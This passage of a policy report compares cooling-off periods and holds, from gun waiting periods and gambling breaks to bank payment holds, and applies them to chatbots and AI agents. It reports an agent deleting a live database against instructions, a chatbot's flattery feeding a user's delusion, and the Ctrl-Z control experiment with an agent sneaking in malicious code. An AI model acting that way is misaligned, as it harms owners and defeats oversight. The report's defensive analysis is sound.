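States might adopt a waiting period just when violence is changing for other reasons, so the team also looked at 19 states where a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. They estimated 17% fewer gun homicides and 6% fewer gun suicides for that period. Homicides by other means did not rise detectably. But the Brady Act also brought in background checks, and the effects of the two measures are hard to separate because they often arrived together.

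Later studies offer stronger evidence that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce suicides than that they reduce homicides. Work led by Griffin Edwards at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found fewer suicides but no fewer homicides, according to the university. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a county-level study by Arnold and Priestley. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, by Schell, Smart and colleagues at RAND (2024), estimates the effects of ten gun policies together. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), follows counties from 1959 to 2019.

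| Study | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer |
| Edwards and colleagues | No reduction | 2–7% fewer |
| Arnold and Priestley | – | 5% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | 1% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Hadah and colleagues | – | 12% fewer |

Schell and colleagues' 95% range for the effect on homicides runs from a 13% decrease to a 14% increase, which excludes the 17% decrease that Luca and colleagues found. Schell and colleagues' method assumes in advance that a single law probably has a small effect, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Even so, Luca and colleagues' homicide result now looks doubtful.

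Hadah and colleagues also found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, as one would expect if the delay itself saves lives. Some of their other results are odd. When states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, more than the 4.5% rise in gun suicides, although a wait for a gun has no obvious bearing on other methods. The researchers also report that deaths fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.92 in the whole population, most of which was white. A modest effect on suicide is plausible, but 12% may be too high.

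Usually nobody is pressuring a gun buyer during the waiting period, whereas a fraudster can use a payment delay to reassure the victim and invent new reasons to pay. Delaying a payment would therefore probably do less good than delaying a gun sale, unless someone else also talks to the victim.

### Forced breaks in online gambling

Gambling sites have tested much shorter delays. By 2020, Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator, was making online players take a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that year with 23,234 of the operator's players. About 60% kept the existing break. The others were randomly assigned a break of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes, each with a logout button.

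The longer the enforced break, the longer players waited after it ended before they gambled again. Among those who usually rushed back, the 15-minute break lengthened this extra wait by 1,863%. They had typically waited only about ten seconds before the trial, so an increase of that size means a wait of a little over three minutes. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) had already reported on the same trial in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, and found that the length of the break did not change how much players bet once they resumed.

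Most of the effect disappeared when everyone went back to the 90-second break. Players who used the logout button stayed away longest, but they probably already wanted to stop. About 97% of players in every group were still active on the site afterwards, so the longer breaks did not drive them away. Data from one operator cannot show whether players gambled elsewhere in the meantime.

An hour's break had a larger immediate effect. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, studied British online casino players who made at least ten deposits in a day. In August 2021 the operator began blocking these players for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit. The share who made no further deposit that day rose from 27% to 68%, and the share who placed no further bet rose from 0.1% to 45%.

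These same-day figures overstate the benefit of the break, because a player who made a tenth deposit at 11:30 p.m. could not bet again before midnight. The next day, the share who deposited was almost unchanged, at 59% compared with 58%, but the share who gambled rose from 66% to 71%. Some players may have come back to bet the money that the break had left in their accounts. The study also compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups. Some of the researchers on both this study and the Norwegian one worked for neccton, which sells player-protection software to gambling operators.

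Two other studies found signs that a break can increase spending or craving. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) compared Norwegian players of gambling machines who had a 90-second break after an hour with similar players who stopped just before the hour. The interrupted players spent more over the next 24 hours, though they may have been keener gamblers to begin with. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) was a laboratory test in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Students who had an eight-minute break reported more craving than those who had three minutes or none. One theory is that interrupting a habit leaves an urge to finish it.

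What people do during a break may matter too. Parke, Dickinson and colleagues found in *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* that a three-minute break did not make gamblers stop sooner, but it slowed their betting during a losing streak. A three-minute task that required active self-control seemed to slow them more than waiting did.

### China's limits on video games

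In November 2019, China limited under-18s nationwide to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays, and none on other days.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of play from before and after China's 2019 playtime rule. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it, an increase they considered too small to matter.

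Their data covered only part of the games industry and did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a drop in children's play. Still, a time limit for minors depends on knowing who is a minor, and a child can get around it by borrowing a parent's account.

### Chatbot breaks that users cannot dismiss

A few AI companies have gone beyond dismissible reminders. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a New York Times columnist during a two-hour conversation, Microsoft limited each chat to five questions and answers, and each user to 50 a day. It said very long sessions could confuse the model, and it cleared the conversation from the model's context after each chat. It raised the limits within days and several more times after that.

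Microsoft also said that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A limit at that length would therefore have affected few conversations, but they would have included both the most troubling ones and some long, harmless projects.

Character.AI imposed much stricter limits on minors. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. It first limited those chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit as the date approached. OpenAI leaves the decision to parents, who since September 2025 have been able to link their account to their teenager's and set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

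In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some conversations, mainly as a precaution in case AI models have a welfare of their own that deserves protection. The feature is for rare cases in which a user asks Claude to end the chat, or persists with harmful or abusive requests after Claude has repeatedly tried to redirect the conversation. The user cannot add to the ended conversation, but can start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there without waiting.

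Lawmakers have mostly not required a real break. The New York and California laws require notices, but users can carry on after reading them. China's December 2025 draft rules for humanlike chatbots called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, a milder measure than its gaming limits.

### How long a break must last

The right length for a break depends on how long the state it targets can last. Fifteen minutes may interrupt a binge, but handgun waiting periods last for days because rage or a suicidal crisis can last longer than an evening. A false belief may persist through a break of either length. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, and he still believed in his discovery each morning despite spending the other ten or so hours away from it.

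Arousal did not change belief in the experiment by Kircanski and colleagues. A break is therefore more promising when a user is about to do something rash, such as resigning or sending a furious letter, than when a delusion has built up over weeks.

A break also calms only the user. When Brooks returned after a night's sleep, ChatGPT still had the earlier messages, which made further agreement likely. To change that, the company would have to clear the model's memory during the break, including the stored user profile, which can also make a model more agreeable.

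Even a full reset would not fix all of a model's faults, and it can erase warning signs that later replies depend on. A company could avoid that loss by keeping a short safety record separate from the conversation, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, and letting the user keep a copy of the old chat.

### New threads and other chatbots

People can often avoid a break by going elsewhere. According to ICPSR, Arnold and Priestley found that handgun waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. The gambling operator Norsk Tipping ran a trial to find a break that would protect players without sending them to sites with fewer safeguards, according to *Research review* by IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators.

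A chatbot user who is made to take a break can open a different chatbot in another browser tab. If only one company enforces long breaks, it may lose its most vulnerable users to a more agreeable competitor, so an industry-wide rule would probably work better.

However, switching to another chatbot can also help. A rule that locked Brooks out of every chatbot would have blocked the second opinion he got from Gemini. Whether switching helps depends on what the user carries over, since someone who pastes the old conversation into a new chatbot gives it the same material to agree with.

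### Cutting off someone in distress

The handgun studies are easy to misapply to suicidal chatbot users. A waiting period keeps a lethal weapon from someone until the crisis has passed, but ending a chat removes only the conversation and leaves the user with whatever means of suicide are at hand. If the chatbot is giving dangerous information, withholding that information while continuing to talk is closer to a waiting period.

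Sudden loss can also cause distress. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight, and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted suicide-prevention resources. A memory reset could feel much the same to someone who sees the chatbot as a friend. Character.AI's gradual reduction at least gave young users some warning.

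Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. The same exception makes sense for any forced break. The company should first connect the user to a person, and close the chat only once someone has answered. A fixed time limit cannot make this exception by itself, because it applies equally to a bored teenager and one in crisis. It needs a detector that suspends the limit for users at risk, and the detector will miss some of them.

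These risks are smaller with agents. A pause does not calm an agent, and if its context is full of failed repairs, restarting from the original instructions may help more than waiting. The right to cancel also works better with agents than in doorstep sales, because it needs no cooperation from a seller. For example, if the software keeps deleted files for 30 days, an owner who notices the loss in that time can restore them.

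## Holds on payments and on agents' actions

A hold applies only where somebody suspects harm, whereas a cooling-off period applies to everyone who makes a certain kind of purchase or payment. A hold therefore inconveniences fewer people and can reasonably last longer. Customers can't click past a hold as they can a warning, so whoever imposes it has a lot of power over other people's money. Most of the rules on holds limit that power.

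The limits on payment holds vary between countries. American brokers can hold a withdrawal for weeks if the customer is old or vulnerable, British banks can delay almost anyone's transfer for a few days, and Singapore's police can restrict a person's bank accounts altogether.

### American holds for older customers

Under Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, a firm may hold a customer's trade or withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited, is exploiting or will try to exploit the customer financially. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

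Staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles make the decision, and the firm must list their job titles in its written procedures. They can impose a hold for 15 to 25 business days. They can add another 30 if the firm has reported the case to a state agency or a court and still believes that exploitation is going on. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless a state agency asks for longer, which it can do by phone as long as the firm keeps a record.

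A firm may restrict a whole account instead of one withdrawal, but it must still allow payments it has no reason to suspect, such as regular bills. If it blocks those too, the rule doesn't protect it from disciplinary action.

Some cases last longer than 11 weeks. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. These slower matters took an average of 26 to 50 business days according to 35% of firms, and 51 to 100 according to 59%. FINRA estimates from this that about 28% of firms have cases that take more than 50 days. But the survey counted firms rather than cases, so a firm with one slow case counts the same as a firm with a hundred. The published figures also don't show how the cases ended.

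Part of the delay arises outside the firm. Brokers told FINRA that the state agencies that investigate abuse of older people sometimes had not finished investigating, or even answered requests for an update, when a hold ran out. FINRA therefore wants to allow three further extensions of 30 business days each, which would bring the maximum hold to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. Before each extension, the firm would have to ask the agency for an update, receive no reply and still believe that exploitation was happening. An agency's failure to reply would therefore help prolong a hold, although it is not evidence that the firm's suspicion was right.

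Critics object to how long the holds can last and to the firm's role as judge. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports short delays but has warned against "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. The securities lawyer Bill Singer told FINRA that a customer's disagreement with the firm should not count as proof of mental incapacity, and that customers need a quick and easy way to disprove a suspicion.

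FINRA acknowledges that holds can make customers miss investment opportunities or deadlines, and that some customers will resent the interference and move their money. It says it cannot estimate the size of these effects. Rule 2165 has been in force since 2018, so firms have had years to record them.

### A shorter delay for any customer

Rule 2165 does not cover a 50-year-old in good health who is about to send money to a fake investment manager. Some brokers already hold such payments under clauses in their account agreements. FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 would give all brokers a standard way to do so, which FINRA calls a "speed bump". Firms could delay a transaction or withdrawal by any adult customer if they reasonably believed fraud was involved, but would not have to.

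FINRA suggested a hold of five business days in January 2026. The version it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 13 August allows ten, according to FINRA (2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) quotes the filing's reasons, which include more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange a meeting in person. FINRA also concedes in the filing that a longer hold ties up the customer's assets for more time.

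This delay is mainly meant to give firms time to persuade customers to abandon the payment. FINRA hopes firms will talk to customers away from the fraudster's influence and explain the type of scam, but the fraudster can also keep calling them during the delay.

The January version gave the firm two business days to notify everyone authorised to use the account, along with the trusted contact, unless it suspected one of them of taking part in the fraud. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, would prefer notice to be optional, and objected to requiring it where the firm suspects fraud but has found no sign that the client is vulnerable. A competent adult may well not want a relative to hear about a doubtful investment.

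The SEC must approve the changes before they take effect. It accepted comments until 30 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, and does not appear to have decided by early December.

On 18 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give mutual funds a similar power. Funds could hold a withdrawal by an older or impaired investor for up to 15 business days, and for another 10 if they confirm exploitation. To use this power, they would have to ask investors to name a trusted contact. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reported the next day that the bill was awaiting the president's signature.

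### Britain's four-day delay

A British bank normally has to complete a transfer by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to take until the end of the fourth business day after receipt if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. It must establish those grounds by the normal deadline.

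The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains what counts as reasonable grounds. The bank needs an objective factual basis, which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. A payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual, since people with steady spending habits sometimes buy a car or pay a builder. The regulator removed the draft guidance's list of fraud types and risk factors because firms feared it would push them to delay every payment that matched an item.

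The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the bank receiving the money. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so without waiting for the fourth day. By the end of the first business day after the order, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the payer needs to provide. It should withhold this information if it suspects that the payer is part of the fraud.

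During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it. The bank has to cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, even if it never makes the payment. It does not have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment.

Some firms asked what to do if the four days end and they are still suspicious but have no new evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority answered that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The bank must therefore either make the payment or refuse it, and a customer who is refused may try another bank. Under the guidance, the bank may try to talk the customer out of going elsewhere.

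There seems to be no published count of how often banks use this power. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many times they had used it in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. In reply, HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026) describes the power and says that payment firms decide case by case whether to use it. HM Treasury's answer to a companion question about the power's effectiveness began the same way.

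Banks may well have the figures. The Financial Conduct Authority expects each bank to record the reason for every delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether the bank completed or refused it. In 2024 the regulator planned to collect this data informally at first and consult later on a permanent system.

The RPC, the committee that checks the government's cost estimates, criticised the Treasury's first assessment partly because it did not put a monetary value on some costs to businesses, but accepted a revised one (*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024).

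### Singapore's restriction orders

In Singapore, a police officer can order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit if there is reason to believe the person will send money to a scammer. This power comes from the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can cancel it early or extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days.

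The first order protected a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. According to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026), a man approached her on social media, moved the conversation to WhatsApp and used AI to appear as Musk on video calls. Over three to four years, she sent him about S$600,000 in transfers of S$1,000 to S$5,000. They spoke late at night, and her family suspected nothing at first.

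In April 2025 she tried to send S$67,000. Standard Chartered Bank noticed, and the police contacted her family. She refused to show anyone the messages and rejected what her daughters and the police told her. She kept trying to send money from her own accounts and her family's, and planned to sell her S$2 million flat and cancel her insurance policies to raise more.

The police issued the order on 10 July. Her daughters called it the best thing that had happened to the family, and one said their father might not have been able to have heart surgery in January without it. Doctors diagnosed their mother with psychosis in late 2025. When the daughters spoke to reporters in March 2026, she still did not believe it had been a scam.

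Her case shows that a hold can protect a victim's money, at least while it lasts, even if it doesn't change the victim's mind. If the police used all five extensions without a gap, her order would have expired in early January. Mothership does not report whether a second order followed.

An order also affects everyday spending. By 15 February 2026, 10 of the 12 people under orders had asked the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police had approved all 10 requests, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). A member of Parliament had asked whether banks could instead set a transaction limit or leave regular bill payments running. The banks said this would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority.

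The table compares the main powers. For Rule 2166, it gives the August proposal's length and the January proposal's rules on notice.

| | FINRA Rule 2165 | Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Brokerage firm | Brokerage firm | Bank or payment firm | Police |
| Whom it covers | People aged 65 or over and impaired adults | Any adult customer | Any payer, though larger businesses can agree to opt out | Anyone likely to pay a scammer |
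| What it stops | A trade or withdrawal | A trade or withdrawal | A transfer | Use of bank accounts and credit |
| Longest period | 55 business days (145 proposed) | 10 business days | Until the end of the fourth business day | 180 days |
| Who hears of it | Account holders and trusted contact | Account holders and trusted contact | Payer | The person and their banks |

### Whether held customers change their minds

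The only published outcomes from these systems come from Singapore. Of the 12 orders issued by 15 February 2026, the police had lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk. Two had run to the 180-day maximum, and nine were still in force.

Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. These victims are also probably among the hardest to persuade, since the police issued only 12 orders in seven and a half months. "No longer at risk" could mean that the victim saw through the scam, that the scammer gave up, or that the family took control of the money.

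The American and British systems offer even less evidence. FINRA's survey measured how long cases took, and its argument for the speed bump relies on research about emotion and knowledge of particular scams. Neither the survey nor the research shows what customers do after ten days without access to their money. A bank can count held payments that customers later cancel, but that count has the same weakness as National Australia Bank's count of abandoned payments.

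A British bank could test how the timing of its call affects customers whose payments it holds. For payments that already met the legal test, it could hold each one and call every customer, randomly choosing whether to call on the first day or the third. It could then compare how many customers in each group cancelled and how many later reported a fraud.

### How much suspicion justifies a hold

The threshold formula for interruptions, C / (C + eL), also applies to holds. Suppose a hold costs an honest customer £50 in delay and annoyance and prevents the loss in half of frauds. The threshold is then 50 / (50 + 7,500), or 0.7%, for a £15,000 investment payment, and 13% for an average purchase scam of £671. On these numbers, warnings are the better choice for most small payments.

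British law probably requires stronger evidence for a hold than the formula does. In the earlier payment example, only about one in 126 flags (0.8%) was correct. That rate justifies holding the £15,000 payment on cost alone, but a bank would struggle to argue that so small a chance of fraud gives it reasonable grounds.

There is a good argument for the stricter test. An average of £50 obscures a few very large losses, such as those of a family that can't complete a house purchase because the deposit is late. Honest customers also haven't agreed to bear those losses to protect someone else. A bank can partly avoid the conflict by investigating further when a signal is weak, and imposing a hold only if it finds something definite.

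### Ways to hold an agent's action

The simplest way to hold an agent's action is to queue it. When the agent asks to delete a database, for example, a gateway (a program between the agent and the systems it uses) stores the request and returns a pending status to the agent. The agent can do other work until its owner approves or rejects the request.

The gateway has to keep the passwords, because an agent with its own access to the database could bypass the queue, as the woman in Singapore tried to do with her family's accounts. Telling the agent to wait is not enough. Replit's agent deleted the live database after Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

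After that incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is reversible staging, in which the agent works on a copy and its changes reach the real system only when the owner accepts them. Shishir Patil and colleagues at Berkeley went further in *GoEX* (2024), proposing software that pairs an agent's actions with ways to undo them and restricts what the agent can reach when an action cannot be undone.

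Staging suits files and databases because the owner can compare the original and the changed version before accepting the change. It is much less useful for anything that leaves the owner's systems. Nobody can take back a password once an attacker has read it, so the gateway has to stop any message containing one before it goes out.

An operator can set a spending limit for payments. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced tokens for purchases through ChatGPT. Each token works for only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A limit like this reduces how much the owner can lose, but it does not make a bad payment less likely.

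In the Singapore case, a cap of S$5,000 per transfer would have let through every payment that made up the S$600,000, which was sent in somewhere between 120 and 600 transfers. An agent under an attacker's control could also split a large payment into small ones, and do it much faster. The limit therefore has to apply to the running total for each payee and to the agent's total spending over a day or a month.

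Delayed execution means that an action takes effect after a set time unless someone cancels it. Amazon's cloud service delays the deletion of encryption keys because data encrypted with a deleted key is lost for good. The customer chooses a wait of 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can use the key. Amazon recommends setting an alarm for any attempt to use it, so the customer can learn that the key is still needed and cancel the deletion.

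This delay applies to every key, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, and the deletion goes ahead when the delay ends. That default is sensible when a person has asked for the deletion and has had a month to reconsider, but it is wrong for an action that the gateway has held on suspicion, because the owner may not have seen the notice. A suspicious action should expire if nobody approves it, and an urgent one should go to a second person.

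Approval also has to cover the exact command. If the agent can edit a queued payment after the owner has approved it, an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then have the agent change it. The gateway can prevent this by locking the amount and account number when the request enters the queue. It should also recheck conditions before acting, since a folder that was safe to delete on Monday may contain new files by Wednesday.

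Some experimental evidence suggests that stopping an agent in the middle of a task can prevent attacks. In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Aryan Bhatt and colleagues had an agent carry out system administration tasks while trying to sneak in malicious code. When a step looked suspicious, the control software had the agent propose that step again, then compared the versions before running anything. The best method cut the attack success rate from 58% to 7% and reduced an honest agent's performance by about 5%.

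That experiment tested a model that was working against its owner. An honest agent that has read an attacker's planted text may propose the same bad payment every time, so the versions would match. The check then needs information from outside the agent's context.

### A supplier's changed bank account

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an agent to pay its invoices, and this month there are 40, totalling £86,000. One, for £18,400, is from a packaging supplier the firm has used for years. The email with it says the supplier has changed banks and needs the money today, or it will stop the next delivery. The agent finds the goods in the delivery records, updates the account number and prepares all 40 payments.

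The gateway compares each account number with the one the firm used last time and finds that this one is new. It holds the £18,400 payment and the change to the supplier's record. If it held only the payment, the firm would pay next month's invoice into the new account, which by then would no longer look new. It also holds any other payment to the same account.

The other 39 payments, worth £67,600, go out as usual. FINRA wants brokers to treat restricted accounts this way, but Singapore's banks said they could not easily do so. The agent keeps matching invoices to orders, but the gateway stops it from replying to the supplier's email because a criminal may be reading that mailbox.

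While the payment is on hold, the gateway checks the records instead of relying on the agent's summary. It can check whether the account name matches the supplier, whether the email came from the usual address and when the invoice is due. If the invoice is due in 12 days, the demand for payment today is a warning sign, and the payment can wait without being late. A member of staff also calls the supplier on a number from an old contract, since the criminal could have supplied the number in the email.

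The owner sees a short notice with the amount, both account numbers, the reason for the hold and the due date. If the supplier confirms the change, the owner releases the payment and the gateway updates the record. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the owner cancels the payment and removes the email from what the agent can read, so that the agent does not try again. If nobody reaches the supplier within two business days, the case goes to the finance manager and the payment stays on hold.

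The firm doesn't need a risk score for this. If the check costs £10 in staff time and prevents 90% of frauds, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 16,560), or 0.06%, so the check is worthwhile even if only one changed account in 1,600 is fraudulent. Suppliers rarely change banks, so staff would not see the notice often enough to stop reading it.

### What a company can hold in a conversation

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT involved no transfer to delay, but OpenAI controls the chatbot's replies and can check one before the user sees it. The timing matters because the user can't undo having read a reply. When ChatGPT told Brooks that his theory could break encryption, a separate program could have held back that claim and shown him the rest of the message. A model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation could then have tested the claim.

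No check can establish whether a user has a cosmic mission, so the company would have to block a reply that says the user has one, or have the model write a different reply.

A company can also put a hold on a chatbot's new memories, since a stored profile of the user can make a model more agreeable. If a classifier finds signs of delusion, the company could queue a new memory about the user's "discovery" instead of saving it. The current chat would continue, but the next one would start without that memory. This resembles the hold on the supplier's record, which stops one false statement from affecting every later payment.

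If the chatbot can send email, the company could hold a message to an employer or a government agency until the next morning. Users can easily get around this by copying the text into their own email. A night's delay may still help someone who would be embarrassed by the message the next day.

None of this resembles the order in Singapore, which kept the woman's family's money safe for months while she went on believing in the fake Musk. A company has nothing equivalent to freeze when the harm is the belief itself, along with the lost sleep and the arguments at home. It also should not delay replies or crisis resources for someone who may be suicidal.

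British banks must tell customers what they are delaying and why, and chatbot users need the same information. Someone who finds claims or memories missing without explanation may conclude that the company is hiding the truth. Singer's objection also applies here, since insisting that a theory is serious is not in itself a sign of illness. A physicist with an odd but sound idea should be able to get a held claim released by showing the work to a human reviewer.

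## Trusted contacts

A hold gives a firm time to change a customer's mind, but the customer may not want to listen to the firm's staff. A daughter or an old friend knows more about the customer's life and may be easier to believe. American brokers therefore ask customers to name a trusted contact whom the firm may call when it is worried about them. Adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a trusted contact since May 2026.

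### What a broker's trusted contact can do

FINRA Rule 4512 requires brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name and contact details of an adult they may call about a customer's account. The rule covers individual customers of every age. A customer who declines can still open the account.

The firm may call the contact about possible exploitation, or to ask about the customer's health, current address or legal guardian. The contact can't place trades, move money or decide whether a held payment goes ahead. Many people misunderstand these limits. The Akron Legal News quotes a law clinic at St. John's University as saying its clients fear that naming a contact gives that person the power to make decisions for them.

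Suppose a retired client who normally withdraws $2,000 a month asks her broker to send $60,000 to a new account abroad. The broker doubts her explanation and passes the case to a supervisor or a specialist team, a step that FINRA's *Senior Investors and Trusted Contact Persons* lists as good practice. A specialist speaks to the client again, then calls her son, whom she named as her trusted contact. He might know that she has a new friend online whom nobody has met, or that she is buying a flat in Spain. Either answer helps the firm decide whether to hold the payment.

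Calling the trusted contact is optional until the firm places a hold under FINRA Rule 2165. The firm then has two business days to notify the contact, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of taking part in the exploitation. FINRA counts an email or a voicemail as notification, so a firm can comply even if the contact doesn't hear the message until the following week.

PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants brokers to be required to place holds and call trusted contacts when they suspect fraud. It argues that these steps could have prevented or reduced many of the losses suffered by its members' clients. But lawyers mostly meet people who have lost money, so they seldom see cases in which a call was unnecessary. A legal duty would also give their clients stronger claims against brokers.

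### How many investors have named one

The best figures on take-up come from *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,861 Americans with investments outside their retirement accounts. In 2024, 42% said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 36% in 2018 and 38% in 2021.

Among those without a trusted contact, 81% did not recall anyone asking them to name one. When asked whether they would name one, 49% said they would be willing to, 28% were unwilling, and the rest were unsure. If everyone who was willing named someone, take-up would reach about 68%. At the recent pace of one percentage point a year, that would take until about 2050.

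Brokers have had to ask customers for a trusted contact since 2018, yet oddly few people remember the question. Some have probably forgotten a line on a long form. Others may never have seen it, because FINRA's examiners found that some firms asked only older customers or left the question out of the letter they send every 36 months to update customers' records.

How a firm asks probably matters too. Among investors who often trade through a person, 70% had a trusted contact, compared with 39% of those who often trade on a website or app. The two groups overlap, and people who use an adviser may differ in other ways, but an adviser's question is harder to skip than a box on a screen. FINRA suggests that forms require a yes or no answer, or that staff ask "Who is your trusted contact?" instead of whether the customer would like to name one. FINRA gives no figures on how much either change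 helps.

### The proposal to say "emergency contact"

In its August filing with the SEC, FINRA proposed letting brokers use the term "emergency contact", which customers already know from schools and doctors' surgeries. The proposal would also make it easier for customers to name one person for all their accounts at a firm, because some name a contact for one account and overlook the others.

NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, warned in March that customers might take "emergency" to mean a medical emergency. A neighbour with a spare key may be the right person to call after a fall, but the customer may not want that neighbour to hear about her savings. NASAA therefore wants firms to explain in writing when they might call the contact, whichever term they use.

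It also suggested that firms confirm the contact's identity before sharing information, ask customers at least once a year whether the contact is still right, and consider taking a second contact as a backup. If a firm can reach neither the customer nor any contact, it could take the case to a supervisor or the authorities.

An identity check would stop a stranger who pretends to be the client's son, but not a fraudster who persuades the client to replace her son with an accomplice as her trusted contact, because the accomplice would then be the person she named. A firm should therefore be suspicious of a recent change of contact, especially if a large withdrawal follows, and call the previous contact if the client's earlier permission still allows it.

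### What happens when a third party steps in

The case for trusted contacts often rests on *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 1,408 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. About 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money.

Of those who engaged, 20% said that a company or agency had intervened or tried to, mostly through people such as bank tellers and money-transfer staff. Among people who reported an intervention, 51% avoided losing money.

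AARP used this result when it launched training for shop staff who sell gift cards. It reasoned that potential victims avoid losing money more than half the time when someone intervenes, so retailers that adopt the training could prevent the theft of tens of millions of dollars a year. This reasoning assumes that everyone who kept their money after an intervention would have lost it otherwise.

The survey's other figures do not support this. Of everyone who engaged with a scammer, 30 out of 53, or about 57%, avoided a loss. If x is the share who avoided a loss without any intervention, then

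0.57 = (0.20 × 0.51) + (0.80 × x)

which makes x about 0.58. People did slightly better when no organisation stepped in. Only about 150 people reported an intervention, so the gap between 51% and 58% could easily be chance.

Interventions may still help. A teller usually steps in when the customer is about to pay, and by then the people who became suspicious early have already dropped out. They are counted as avoiding a loss without help, which makes the group without interventions look better. A fair comparison would need people who reached the counter at the same stage of a scam but whose teller said nothing.

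In the survey, people who chose not to discuss the offer with anyone, or had nobody to discuss it with, were more likely to lose money. One respondent's children said they were pretty sure it was a scam. But someone who asks their children about an offer may already have doubts, and a victim who has promised secrecy will not ask. The result is a good reason to talk to someone, but it does not show what happens when a broker calls a relative the customer has avoided telling.

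The respondents were also unusual. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people and received 1,408 usable answers, only 23 of which concerned investment scams, the kind a broker is most likely to encounter.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to measure whether naming a trusted contact reduces fraud losses. Comparing customers with and without a contact would mislead, because those with one more often have an adviser who might notice a scam anyway. They also have at least one person they trust, and DeLiema and colleagues found that people who lost money were lonelier.

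A contact can prevent a loss only if several things go right. The share of losses that the system prevents is roughly

n × d × r × s

where n is the share of victims who have named someone, d is the chance that the firm suspects the fraud in time, r is the chance that it reaches the contact in time, and s is the chance that the call changes the outcome. Only n has a published estimate, and that is for investors in general. Suppose d is 50%, r is 80% and s is 50%. With 42% take-up, trusted contacts would prevent about 8% of losses. Raising take-up to 68% would increase that to about 14%. If only 20% of victims had named someone, because isolated people are more likely to be victims, the figure would be 4%.

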